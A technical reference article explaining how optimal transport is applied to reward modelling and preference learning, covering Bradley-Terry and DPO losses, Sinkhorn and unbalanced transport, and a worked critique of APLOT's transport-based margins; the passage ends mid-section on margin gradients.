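# Optimal transport in preference learning and reward modelling

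## Reward models, pairwise losses and optimal transport

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from comparisons. A person picks the better of two options, and after many such choices the system can predict which option people will pick. Companies that build large language models use it to turn a program that continues text into an assistant whose answers people find useful. Comparisons suit this purpose because, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), they are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

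Optimal transport is the problem of moving one distribution of mass onto another at the least total cost. Gaspard Monge posed it in 1781, and Leonid Kantorovich gave it the form that most people now use in 1942. Since 2024, several research groups have used optimal transport to train reward models and language models. The usual training losses deal with one pair of answers at a time, whereas a transport problem deals with a whole group of answers, tokens or labels at once. How much this helps depends on what the usual losses already do.

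### Preference data and the reward model

Each record of preference data contains a prompt and two responses to it. The response an annotator preferred is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response. In the procedure Rafailov and colleagues describe, developers first fine-tune a language model on good examples, then sample two responses from it for each prompt and ask people which one they prefer.

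They then train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. It usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with one extra layer on top to produce the score. The reward model scores responses in place of the annotators, who can't read the millions that a language model produces in training.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its responses score well. Writing π for the model in training, π₀ for the reference model it started from, x for a prompt and y for a response, the aim is to maximise

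E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

where r is the reward and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The number β sets the price of drifting away from the reference model. Without that price, the language model could wander off to strange responses on which the reward model is unreliable. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

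Developers also use reward models to pick the highest-scoring of several responses to one prompt, or to score a large dataset and keep the best part for training. Unlike picking among responses to one prompt, filtering a dataset involves comparing scores across different prompts.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

Nearly all of this work rests on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the subject, treats it as the canonical starting point. Each item has a hidden positive strength, and the probability that item i beats item j is i's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is e raised to the power of a reward, the probability that the chosen response y₊ beats the rejected response y₋ becomes

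P( y₊ beats y₋ ) = σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap, Δ. The loss for one pair is −log σ(Δ), and the training loss is its average over the dataset. This is logistic regression on reward differences. It is also a pairwise loss, because each term depends only on one chosen and one rejected response.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap Δ is −σ(−Δ), or −1/(1 + e^Δ). Each pair's update raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one in proportion to the magnitude of this derivative.

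| Reward gap | Loss | Push |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The loss gradient with respect to the gap is therefore more than nine times as large for a pair with a gap of 0.2 as for a pair with a gap of 3, so the loss concentrates on hard pairs without added weighting.

One argument for transport methods comes from *APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025), which uses optimal transport to help train reward models. It objects that Bradley-Terry training only requires the chosen response to score higher and "neglects the relative magnitude of the score difference". Taken literally, that is wrong, because the loss and its gradient both change with the gap between the scores at every point. A narrower version of the objection is stronger. The loss depends only on this gap, so a pair of near-paraphrases and a pair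 of responses with nothing in common get the same loss if their gaps are equal. One remedy is a margin, the amount by which the chosen response must outscore the other before the loss treats the pair as settled.

Favouring hard pairs also has a drawback, because a small or negative gap doesn't always mean that the model has yet to learn something. The two responses may be equally good, or the annotator may have clicked on the wrong one. A mislabelled pair that the model scores correctly, with a gap of −2 according to the wrong label, gets a push of 0.88. Any method that gives more weight to difficult pairs will also give more weight to ties and mislabelled pairs, unless it can identify them.

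### Scores for different prompts

Take any reward r and add to it a quantity c(x) that depends on the prompt alone, so that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

r′(x, y₊) − r′(x, y₋) = r(x, y₊) + c(x) − r(x, y₋) − c(x) = r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)

The gap is the same, so the probability, the loss and the gradient with respect to the gap are the same too. Rafailov and colleagues state this as a lemma and extend it to the Plackett-Luce model, which covers rankings of more than two responses.

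Suppose a reward model gives the chosen and rejected responses to prompt A scores of 2.0 and 1.8, and those to prompt B scores of 0.5 and −2.5. The gaps are 0.2 and 3, and the total Bradley-Terry loss is about 0.65. Adding 10 to both scores for prompt A changes neither the gaps nor the loss. But the chosen response to B, which scored 1.3 below the rejected response to A, now scores 11.3 below it. Because the loss is the same in both cases, it provides no basis for comparing scores across the two prompts.

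The ambiguity is harmless for reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues also show that two rewards that differ only by a prompt-dependent term lead to the same best language model under the penalised objective. Developers often remove the ambiguity by shifting the rewards to average zero for each prompt, but this is a convention and doesn't show which prompts have better answers. A pointwise loss does determine the prompt-dependent term, because it fits each response's score to that response's own rating and so penalises scores that are too high or too low for their prompt.

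The ambiguity matters in practice when a method subtracts scores from different prompts. Li and colleagues do this in their cost matrix, which uses the score of the chosen response in one pair minus the score of the rejected response in another. Such differences are probably not just noise, because one network scores every prompt, and whatever it learns about clear or careless writing from one prompt carries over to others. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), comparisons are meaningful between items or features connected by similar training comparisons. If annotators compare code only with code, the training data provide no basis for comparing scores for code with scores for other kinds of text.

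In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) measured how useful the cross-prompt part of a score is. They took 378 prompts with four responses each from HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30 percent of responses that a reward model scored highest. Across six open reward models, three of them trained on pairwise preferences, the average rating of the kept responses ranged from 3.20 to 3.33. Random selection would have given an average of 2.83.

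The researchers then estimated each prompt's mean score from separately generated responses and subtracted it, which leaves the rankings within each prompt unchanged. The average rating of the selected set still fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, and the two largest falls were in models trained on pairwise preferences. The prompt-level part of those scores therefore carried useful information, although the loss did not guarantee that it would.

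On HelpSteer2, a later dataset, human ratings hardly vary from prompt to prompt, yet differences between prompts made up 34 to 64 percent of the variance in the six models' scores. Much of that variance therefore reflected something other than the human ratings. Bradley-Terry training leaves the prompt level of the reward undetermined, and training on it directly worked better in matched runs on HelpSteer2 pairs with a model of 1.7 billion parameters. A loss that included each pair's correct mean rating led to selected responses rated 0.18 points higher than Bradley-Terry training did (95 percent interval 0.12 to 0.24). A reward difference between prompts is best treated as noisy evidence, and its reliability depends on the reward model and the data.

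### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does away with the separate reward model and trains the language model itself on the pairs. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues starts from the penalised objective above, whose best solution has a known form:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The model raises the probability of each response according to its reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

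r(x, y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

and the last term depends only on the prompt. It is a c(x) of exactly the kind that the Bradley-Terry loss ignores, so it cancels from the gap. What remains is the DPO loss:

−log σ( β · log( π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x) ) − β · log( π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x) ) )

DPO scores a response by its implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio between the response's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. DPO relies on the same invariance that makes comparisons of scores across prompts doubtful.

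The gradient has the same form as before. Each pair gets the weight σ(−Δ), where Δ is now the gap in implicit reward, and the update makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weight and found that it could make the language model degenerate, which suggests that the extra weight on hard pairs matters. If β is 0.1, a gap of 3 means that the two log-ratios differ by 30, which is large for a short answer but less so for one of several hundred tokens.

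Implicit rewards are no more comparable across prompts than ordinary rewards. Dropping β · log Z(x) chooses a particular constant for each prompt, and annotators' choices give no reason to prefer that constant to any other. The resulting score measures how much more or less likely a response is under the trained model than under the reference model.

Terminology varies between papers. In *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (2024), Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues call DPO "pointwise" because it imposes a condition on each triple of prompt, chosen response and rejected response separately. DPO is more commonly called a pairwise loss, like the Bradley-Terry loss.

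### Discrete optimal transport

Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, describes optimal transport as a way of comparing distributions by working out how mass should move between them. The discrete case, which is the one that matters for preference data, starts with a set of n items with weights a₁ to aₙ and a set of m items with weights b₁ to bₘ. The weights are non-negative and sum to one within each set. The two sets could be the chosen and rejected responses in a mini-batch (the small set of training examples that one update uses) or the tokens of two texts.

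A cost matrix C gives the price of matching: the entry Cᵢⱼ is the cost of moving one unit of mass from item i of the first set to item j of the second. A transport plan T is a table of the same shape, whose entry Tᵢⱼ is the amount of mass that moves from i to j. The problem, as Nguyen (2025) sets it out in *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport*, is to

minimise Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ, subject to Tᵢⱼ ≥ 0, Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ = aᵢ for every row i, and Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ = bⱼ for every column j

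The row constraints require every item in the first set to send out all its mass, and the column constraints require every item in the second set to receive exactly its share. Monge's version required each item to send all its mass to one destination, which is sometimes impossible, for instance when two items must supply three equal ones. Kantorovich's version allows an item's mass to be split among several destinations.

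Take two items on each side, all with weight ½, and a cost matrix with rows (1, 3) and (2, 1). Once the top-left entry of the plan is t, the constraints fix the rest: the top-right and bottom-left entries must both be ½ − t, and the bottom-right entry must be t. The total cost is

1·t + 3·(½ − t) + 2·(½ − t) + 1·t = 2.5 − 3t

with t somewhere between 0 and ½. The cost falls as t grows, so the best choice is t = ½. That is the diagonal plan, which matches the first item with the first and the second with the second at a cost of 1. The opposite plan, with t = 0, costs 2.5.

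If the bottom-right cost rises from 1 to 6, the diagonal plan costs ½·1 + ½·6 = 3.5. The opposite plan still costs 2.5, so it is now the best plan. The first item loses its low-cost partner although none of its own costs have changed. This happens because optimal transport minimizes the total cost of all the matches together, so a change in one item's costs can change how the other items are matched.

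Adding the same number to every entry in a row of the cost matrix does not change the best plan, because the row's total mass is fixed and the cost of every permitted plan therefore changes by the same amount. The same is true of columns. This resembles the invariance of the Bradley-Terry loss, and it is relevant to the cross-prompt problem. If the cost were proportional to the difference between two scores, a prompt's constant would add one number to a row and another to a column, which would not affect the plan. Li and colleagues pass the difference through a sigmoid first, so the constant can affect the plan.

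The transport problem is a linear programme, and standard solvers take time of order n³ log n for two sets of n items. When the items are numbers and the cost is a convex function of their difference, sorting the two lists solves the problem. Otherwise, most machine-learning methods use an approximation.

### Entropic regularisation and the Sinkhorn algorithm

In *Sinkhorn Distances* (2013), Cuturi made the approximation popular in machine learning by adding an entropy term to the objective:

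minimise Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ − ε · H(T), with H(T) = −Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ log Tᵢⱼ

under the same row and column constraints. Entropy is high when a plan spreads its mass over many entries, so the extra term rewards spreading, and ε sets how strongly. The regularised problem always has exactly one solution. It is also much easier to solve. Every linear programme has a companion problem, its dual, and *Lectures on optimization* (2026) traces the gain to the fact that entropy removes the constraints from the dual.

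The solution has a simple shape, set out in *A Review on Modern Computational Optimal Transport Methods* (2020):

Tᵢⱼ = uᵢ · exp( −Cᵢⱼ / ε ) · vⱼ

with one unknown positive factor for each row and one for each column. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds these factors by turns. It starts from the table of exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε), multiplies each row so that its sum is right, then multiplies each column so that its sum is right, which upsets the rows a little, and then goes back to the rows. Each round upsets the sums less than the one before. For the first example, with cost rows (1, 3) and (2, 1) and ε = 1, the steps are as follows.

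| Step | T₁₁ | T₁₂ | T₂₁ | T₂₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.368 | 0.050 | 0.135 | 0.368 |
| Rows scaled to ½ | 0.440 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 0.366 |
| Columns scaled to ½ | 0.383 | 0.070 | 0.117 | 0.430 |
| Rows again | 0.423 | 0.077 | 0.107 | 0.393 |
| Limit | 0.409 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.409 |

The limit has a transport cost of 1.27, compared with 1 for the exact solution. With ε = 0.1, the off-diagonal entries fall below one millionth and the plan is almost exactly diagonal. With ε = 10, the diagonal entries are 0.27 and the others 0.23, so the mass is spread almost evenly. The effect of ε therefore depends on its size relative to the differences between costs. When ε is large relative to those differences, the plan hardly depends on the costs, and a sum of costs weighted by the plan is close to a plain average.

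Accepting this blur makes the computation faster. Cuturi reported that the algorithm ran several orders of magnitude faster than transport solvers, which he said required a prohibitive amount of computation beyond a few hundred dimensions. For a given precision, the running time grows with the square of the number of items, and the steps are multiplications that graphics processors do well.

Even when transport distances are fast to compute, they are hard to estimate from samples in high dimensions. According to Nguyen, the error of an estimate from n samples in d dimensions shrinks only like n^(−1/d) when d is large. In ten dimensions, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many samples. Embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent texts or tokens, often have thousands of dimensions. Unless the embeddings in a dataset fill far fewer dimensions than that, the transport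 problem on one mini-batch poorly approximates the problem on the whole dataset.

### Unbalanced and partial transport

The constraints so far force all the mass to move, however expensive some of it is. Unbalanced transport relaxes this by letting the row and column sums deviate from the input weights, as *Scalable Approximate Algorithms for Optimal Transport Linear Models* (2025) defines it, and charging a penalty for the deviation. With the usual choice of penalty the problem is to

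minimise Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ + τ · KL( row sums of T ‖ a ) + τ · KL( column sums of T ‖ b )

over all non-negative tables T. Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence in a version for weights that need not sum to one, KL(p ‖ a) = Σᵢ ( pᵢ log(pᵢ/aᵢ) − pᵢ + aᵢ ). The effect is easiest to see with one item of weight a on each side and a cost of c between them. Setting the derivative to zero gives a moved mass of a · e^(−c/2τ). With τ = 1, a match that costs 1 keeps 61 percent of its mass and a match that costs 6 keeps 5 percent. As τ grows, both figures approach 100 percent and the problem turns back into the balanced one. Many methods add the entropy term here as well, and a variant of the Sinkhorn algorithm solves the result.

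Partial transport sets a budget instead. The user picks a fraction s between 0 and 1, and the problem is to

minimise Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ, subject to Tᵢⱼ ≥ 0, Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ ≤ aᵢ, Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ ≤ bⱼ and Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ = s

The sums may be less than the weights, but the total must equal s. In the earlier example with cost rows (1, 3) and (2, 6), one high-cost entry prevented the low-cost match between the two first items. With s = ½, the best plan puts all its mass on that match, at a cost of 0.5, and leaves the two second items unmatched. This is attractive when some of the data is bad, provided that the bad items are the high-cost ones and someone can guess s. The plan discards good data if s is too low and includes bad matches if s is too high.

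### Relations between different pairs

A pairwise loss on a mini-batch of 64 preference pairs uses 64 reward gaps, one for each pair. A cost matrix between the 64 chosen and 64 rejected responses has 4,096 entries. The 64 on the diagonal correspond to pairs that an annotator compared. The other 4,032 relate responses from different pairs, and a pairwise loss has no terms for them.

Some of these relations look informative. Suppose the chosen response in one pair is a polite refusal to explain how to make a poison, and the rejected response in another pair is a nearly identical refusal to explain how to make soap. The reward model has to score the first refusal above its alternative and the second below its alternative. Each pair may look easy on its own, but comparing them shows that the score has to depend on the request, not just the wording of the response. A transport problem whose cost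 depends on similarity has an entry for these two refusals, and a plan can put weight on it.

Melnyk and colleagues argue that improving each chosen response over its rejected partner doesn't produce a preference at the level of the distribution, which depends on how the rewards of all chosen responses compare with the rewards of all rejected ones. Unlike Bradley-Terry training and DPO, this comparison doesn't require paired data, so it can be made between a set of good responses and a set of bad ones to unrelated prompts.

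Ordinary training also links the pairs, though indirectly, because they all update the same network. The two refusals affect many of the same parameters, and over many updates training has to find values that work for both, even without a cost matrix. A transport step makes the relation explicit within a single update, which may speed up learning or change the final result, but it has to do better than ordinary training.

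Annotators also didn't judge any of the 4,032 extra entries, such as whether a good answer about soap is better than a bad answer about poison. The entries are computed from embeddings and current reward scores, so they can be no better than those inputs and the formula that combines them.

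## A cost matrix built from similarity and reward gaps

APLOT fills every entry of such a table with one formula. For a mini-batch of N preference pairs, Li and colleagues set each chosen response against each rejected one. The cost of matching chosen response i with rejected response j is

Cᵢⱼ = g · Sᵢⱼ + (1 − g) · ( 1 − σ(Δᵢⱼ) )

Here Sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Δᵢⱼ is the score of chosen response i minus the score of rejected response j, and σ is the sigmoid from the Bradley-Terry loss. The number g sets the relative weight of the two terms.

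Both terms are large when a match is difficult. The similarity term is large when the model represents the two texts similarly. The reward term, 1 − σ(Δᵢⱼ), is the Bradley-Terry probability that the rejected response wins, so it's large when the rejected response's reward is close to or higher than the chosen one's.

### Embeddings and the balance between the terms

Li and colleagues compute each embedding by running the prompt and response through the model together and taking the last hidden state of the last non-padding token. By that point the model has processed the whole text, so the vector reflects both the prompt and the response. Two responses to the same prompt will therefore usually have more similar embeddings than responses to unrelated prompts.

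A standard reward model also computes its score from this vector, by taking its dot product with a vector of trained weights w. If two embeddings have the same length L and similarity S, their scores can differ by at most ‖w‖ · L · √(2 − 2S). Raising S from 0.2 to 0.9 lowers this maximum difference by about 65 percent. The two terms of the cost therefore overlap, because responses with nearly identical embeddings can't have very different scores.

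Pairs of similar texts and pairs with small reward gaps don't overlap completely. Li and colleagues use both measures because similarity alone ignores what the reward model has already learned. Two solutions to a sum may share every word except the final number, but if the reward model has learned to check that number, the pair is no longer hard. A small reward gap can also occur between two very different texts, such as a dull correct answer and a lively wrong one.

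They tested several values of g by training a two-billion-parameter model on 40,000 preference pairs. Accuracy was highest for values between about 0.4 and 0.6, and 0.5 was best on all three test datasets. Because they compared the values on those same datasets, 0.5 may fit them slightly too well. The finding that both terms help is probably more reliable than the exact value.

Equal weights don't give the terms equal influence. At g = 0.5, raising the similarity by 0.1 always adds 0.05 to the cost, but the effect of widening the reward gap depends on its starting value. Going from 0 to 1 lowers the cost by about 0.12, while going from 3 to 4 lowers it by less than 0.02. Once the model ranks most matches confidently, differences in cost come mainly from similarity.

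### From the plan to a margin

Every chosen response gets a weight of 1/N and so does every rejected response. Li and colleagues then compute an entropic transport plan T, with the entropy weight ε set to 0.1. The margin of pair i adds up the plan weights in row i, each multiplied by its cost:

μᵢ = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

Training then requires the reward gap of pair i to exceed μᵢ. The sum runs over all rejected responses in the mini-batch, so a pair's margin can depend mostly on matches with other pairs' responses.

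Each row of the plan sums to 1/N, so a margin is 1/N times a weighted average of the costs in its row. No cost can exceed 1, so no margin can exceed 1/N. Li and colleagues list a global batch size of 128. If one transport problem covers the whole batch and the code follows the published formulas without rescaling, every margin is below 0.008.

### A mini-batch of two pairs

This example was calculated for this reference from invented scores and similarities. In pair 1, the chosen response scores 1.0 and the rejected response scores 0.8, so the reward gap is 0.2, and their similarity is 0.9. In pair 2, the scores are 0.2 and −1.0, so the gap is 1.2, and the similarity is 0.5. Pair 1 is harder on both counts because its responses are more similar and their scores are closer. With g = 0.5, the four costs are as follows.

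| Match | Similarity | Reward gap | 1 − σ(gap) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen 1 with rejected 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.450 | 0.675 |
| Chosen 1 with rejected 2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.119 | 0.160 |
| Chosen 2 with rejected 1 | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.646 | 0.473 |
| Chosen 2 with rejected 2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.231 | 0.366 |

All the weights are ½, so one number t fixes the plan. Each annotated pair gets a plan weight of t and each match across the pairs gets ½ − t. The total cost is

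t · (0.675 + 0.366) + (½ − t) · (0.160 + 0.473) = 0.316 + 0.408t

This cost rises with t, so the optimal plan has t = 0. It matches each chosen response with the other pair's rejected response and puts no weight on the comparisons the annotators made.

The entropy term brings back a little of that weight. An entropic plan has the form uᵢ · exp(−Cᵢⱼ/ε) · vⱼ. Multiplying the two diagonal entries and dividing by the other two cancels the unknown factors and leaves

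t² / (½ − t)² = exp( −0.408 / 0.1 ) ≈ 0.017

This gives t ≈ 0.057 and ½ − t ≈ 0.443. About 89 percent of the mass still goes across the pairs. The margins are

μ₁ = 0.057 · 0.675 + 0.443 · 0.160 ≈ 0.11

μ₂ = 0.443 · 0.473 + 0.057 · 0.366 ≈ 0.23

The harder pair gets less than half the margin of the easier one.

### Why the plan puts little weight on hard matches

Li and colleagues want the opposite. They write that the margin should be larger "for samples with high semantic similarity but low reward difference", and that their formula will give larger margins to pairs that are harder to distinguish. The cost formula fits this aim, because pair 1 has the highest cost in the table. But the plan, which is computed next, minimises total cost and so puts the least weight on the entries that are supposed to produce the large margins.

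Using the same four costs with different plans separates the effect of the plan from the effect of the cost.

| Plan | Weight on each annotated pair | Margin of pair 1 | Margin of pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated pairs only | 0.500 | 0.338 | 0.183 |
| Spread evenly | 0.250 | 0.209 | 0.210 |
| Entropy weight 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.109 | 0.230 |
| Cheapest plan | 0 | 0.080 | 0.236 |

Without transport, setting each margin from the annotated pair's own cost gives the harder pair nearly twice the margin of the easier one. Spreading the transport weight evenly makes the margins almost equal, and minimising the transport cost gives the easier pair the larger margin. Tuning the entropy weight ε doesn't help in this example, because the harder pair gets the larger margin only when the transport weight on each annotated pair exceeds about 0.252, and that weight stays below 0.25 for every positive ε.

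Optimal transport usually assigns lower costs to pairs of more similar items. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes each entry of the cost matrix as the discrepancy between two samples, so the minimum-cost plan matches similar items. Li and colleagues also call their cost a distance, but it increases with similarity, so near-duplicates count as far apart.

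An earlier method, from *Hard Negative Sampling via Regularized Optimal Transport for Contrastive Representation Learning* (Jiang, Ishwar and Aeron, 2021), uses the usual sign to find hard examples. It trains a network to place related items close together and unrelated ones, called negatives, far apart. The most instructive negatives are those the network currently places close to the item in question. The transport cost is half the squared distance between embeddings, so the minimum-cost plan selects these hard negatives. A larger entropy weight makes the selected negatives less hard.

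Seeking out hard matches risks training the network to map every item to the same vector, which Jiang and colleagues prove is an optimal solution if the plan can always choose the worst possible negatives. They use entropy to prevent this, and forbid an item from being its own negative. APLOT would probably face less of this risk, because its loss still requires the chosen response in each annotated pair to score higher. In the example, reversing the sign of the cost when computing the plan but keeping the original cost in the margin formula would give margins of 0.31 and 0.19, the order that Li and colleagues intend.

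The margin formula also assigns some of the difficulty to the wrong pair. Pair 1 is hard partly because its rejected response scores 0.8, which is higher than the score of pair 2's chosen response. The column constraint requires that rejected response to receive its full mass, and in the lowest-cost plan the mass comes from chosen response 2. The formula sums costs by row, so the cost of this match goes into pair 2's margin, where it accounts for 0.21 of the 0.23.

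A larger mini-batch leaves even less weight on the annotated pairs, because each chosen response has more alternatives. Suppose a batch has 32 pairs, each annotated match costs 0.3 more than the other matches, and the others all cost the same. With an entropy weight of 0.1, each chosen response sends about 0.2 percent of its mass to its own rejected partner, compared with about 3 percent under an even spread. The difficulty of a pair would then have almost no direct effect on its own margin. Real costs vary much more than this, but the shared prompt tends to raise the cost of annotated matches in any batch.

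### When harder pairs get larger margins

The aim is met when the annotated matches have low costs relative to the alternatives. Based on the reward gaps alone, they do in the example, where the values of 1 − σ(gap) total 0.68 for the annotated matches and 0.76 for the cross-pair ones. The similarities reverse this, because they total 1.4 for the annotated matches and 0.5 for the cross-pair ones. If the two prompts were almost the same question, the cross-pair similarities might both be 0.85. The plan would then put 72 percent of its mass on the annotated matches, and the margins would be 0.31 for pair 1 and 0.24 for pair 2.

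Li and colleagues sample from broad preference datasets, so mini-batches of near-identical prompts are probably rare, though sorting the data by subject would make them more common. Dropping the similarity term alone isn't enough. At g = 0 the plan puts 60 percent of its mass on the annotated pairs, but pair 2 still gets the larger margin, 0.20 against 0.16. The other 40 percent includes the high-cost match between chosen response 2 and the rejected response that outscores it.

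The method can also meet the aim when a chosen response is hard to match with anything. All the mass in its row must be transported, so if the response scores below most of the rejected responses and resembles them, even its lowest-cost matches have a high cost and its margin is large. This may suit some hard pairs, particularly those where the model undervalues a good answer. It doesn't cover pairs that are hard because the model overvalues the rejected response, as in the example. It also relies on comparing a chosen response with answers to other prompts.

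### Similarity between answers to different questions

The two responses in an annotated pair share a prompt, so differences between their embeddings come from the responses themselves. High similarity suggests that the model encodes little that distinguishes them.

Between pairs, cosine similarity can be high for several reasons that it cannot distinguish. Two texts may have similar embeddings because they are about the same subject, or because they have the same length, language or tone. Since the reward model trains its embeddings while it learns to score, similarity may also reflect the quality that the model predicts.

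The labels "chosen" and "rejected" don't carry over from one prompt to another either. Suppose one annotator prefers a decent explanation of volcanoes to a poor one, while another rejects a decent explanation of earthquakes in favour of an excellent one. The chosen volcano answer and the rejected earthquake answer may be equally good. If so, the model is right to give them similar embeddings and scores, yet the cost matrix assigns a high cost to matching them. The refusals to explain poison and soap are just as similar, but their similarity does indicate something the model still has to learn.

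### Reward gaps across prompts

Pairwise training doesn't fix the additive constant in a prompt's scores, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that people shouldn't read a raw score as an absolute utility. In the cost matrix, this affects only the off-diagonal entries, where the two prompts' constants don't cancel.

In the example, adding 2 to both scores for the second prompt raises the chosen response's score to 2.2 and the rejected response's to 1.0. The reward gaps in the two annotated pairs stay at 0.2 and 1.2, so the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss does not change. But the cost of matching chosen response 1 with rejected response 2 rises from 0.160 to 0.350, and the cost of matching chosen response 2 with rejected response 1 falls from 0.473 to 0.249. The margins become 0.19 for pair 1 and 0.13 for pair 2.

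Pair 1 now has the larger margin, as Li and colleagues want, although neither pair has become easier or harder. The plan hardly changes, with the weight on each annotated pair falling from 0.057 to 0.049. Most of the change in the margins comes from the costs that the plan multiplies. Which pair has the larger margin therefore depends on a constant that the annotators' choices do not determine.

How often this happens depends on how much score levels vary between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found large differences between prompts on HelpSteer2, so shifts big enough to change margins are plausible. The sigmoid limits the effect, since with g = 0.5 no constant can change any single cost by more than 0.5.

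### What could justify the comparison

The best defence of comparing responses across prompts is in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024). Sun, Shen and Ton assume that one smooth function maps the embedding of any prompt and response to its true reward, so a comparison between any two embeddings provides information about that function, whether or not they share a prompt. They prove that, with enough comparisons, a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss recovers differences in reward over a large part of the embedding space.

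This result doesn't remove the ambiguity for ordinary preference data. The embedding normally contains enough information to identify the prompt, so a constant that depends on the prompt is also a function of the embedding, and same-prompt comparisons cannot determine it. Smoothness makes large jumps in this constant less likely between neighbouring prompts, but relating the constants of distant prompts requires something else.

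Labels can provide that connection. Sun and colleagues show that two randomly drawn responses differ more in quality, on average, when they answer different prompts than when they answer the same one, provided the scores for each prompt follow a bell curve. Annotators make fewer mistakes when the difference is larger. In their model, an annotator labels 67 percent of same-prompt pairs correctly when the answers are close in quality, and 84 percent when the variance in quality is ten times as large.

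They then trained reward models on 40,000 labelled pairs from two datasets about helpful and harmless behaviour, with responses from six language models. Some reward models were trained on pairs that shared a prompt, and others on pairs drawn at random across prompts. They used each reward model to pick the best of 500 responses, and the models trained on cross-prompt pairs gave better picks. The advantage was greatest when the two responses to each prompt were similar in quality. It shrank when they paired the best and worst of ten responses, though the cross-prompt labels still did no evident harm.

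This is good evidence that cross-prompt comparisons can carry useful information, although open reward models both supplied the labels and judged the results. If those models learned from same-prompt pairs, the levels they assign to different prompts are open to the same doubt. Human annotators might also find such comparisons much harder. More importantly, Sun and colleagues obtained a label for every cross-prompt pair in their training data, whereas APLOT's off-diagonal entries have no labels.

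Another possible defence is to compare responses only when their prompts are similar. In *Relative Preference Optimization*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) build the same table of chosen against rejected responses, but use it to train a language model directly with implicit rewards. They weight each entry by exp(−d/τ), where d is the distance between the embeddings of the two prompts, and scale each row so that its weights sum to one. This is the row-scaling step of the Sinkhorn algorithm, with the distance between prompts as the cost and no column constraint. With τ = 0.5 and seven unrelated prompts at a distance of 1, the annotated pair keeps about half the weight in its row.

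Yin and colleagues compared several ways of weighting the table, using a seven-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 judged the trained model's responses against the chosen responses in the test data.

| Training method | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| DPO, annotated pairs only | 72.26 |
| Equal weight on every entry | 68.36 |
| 80 percent on the annotated pair, the rest spread evenly | 69.92 |
| Weights by prompt similarity | 78.52 |

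Adding indiscriminate cross-prompt comparisons lowered the win rate, but concentrating on related prompts raised it above DPO's. All four rates are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test with 256 prompts and a standard error of almost 3 percentage points for each rate. The 6-point gain over DPO is therefore suggestive, and the losses from the cruder weightings are weaker evidence. The direction of these changes agrees with the argument about prompt constants. Yin and colleagues note that the normalising term Z(x) no longer cancels between prompts, but they ignore it because they assume that similar prompts have similar values of Z(x) and that dissimilar prompts get little weight.

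This defence doesn't apply to APLOT as it stands. Its similarity term raises the transport cost between related texts, so, among entries with equal reward gaps, the plan moves weight towards the least related prompts. For those entries, neither similarity nor smoothness gives much reason to trust the difference in rewards. Bad comparisons probably do less harm in APLOT than in the method of Yin and colleagues, whose loss directly pushes apart the rewards of responses to different prompts, because in APLOT they change the size of a margin and the loss still compares only the two responses that an annotator saw.

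## Turning transport cost into a margin for each pair

The simplest way to use a margin m is to subtract it from the reward gap Δ inside the Bradley-Terry loss:

−log σ( Δ − m )

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the version with the same m for every pair as a common extension. The loss doesn't enforce a strict minimum gap between the two scores, although the guide says it ensures one. A pair whose gap equals its margin has a loss of 0.69, the same as a pair with equal scores under the ordinary loss, and the loss falls gradually as the gap widens.

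### Effect on the gradient

With a margin, the push on a pair (the size of the loss derivative with respect to the gap) becomes σ(m − Δ).

| Reward gap | No margin | Margin of 1 | Margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

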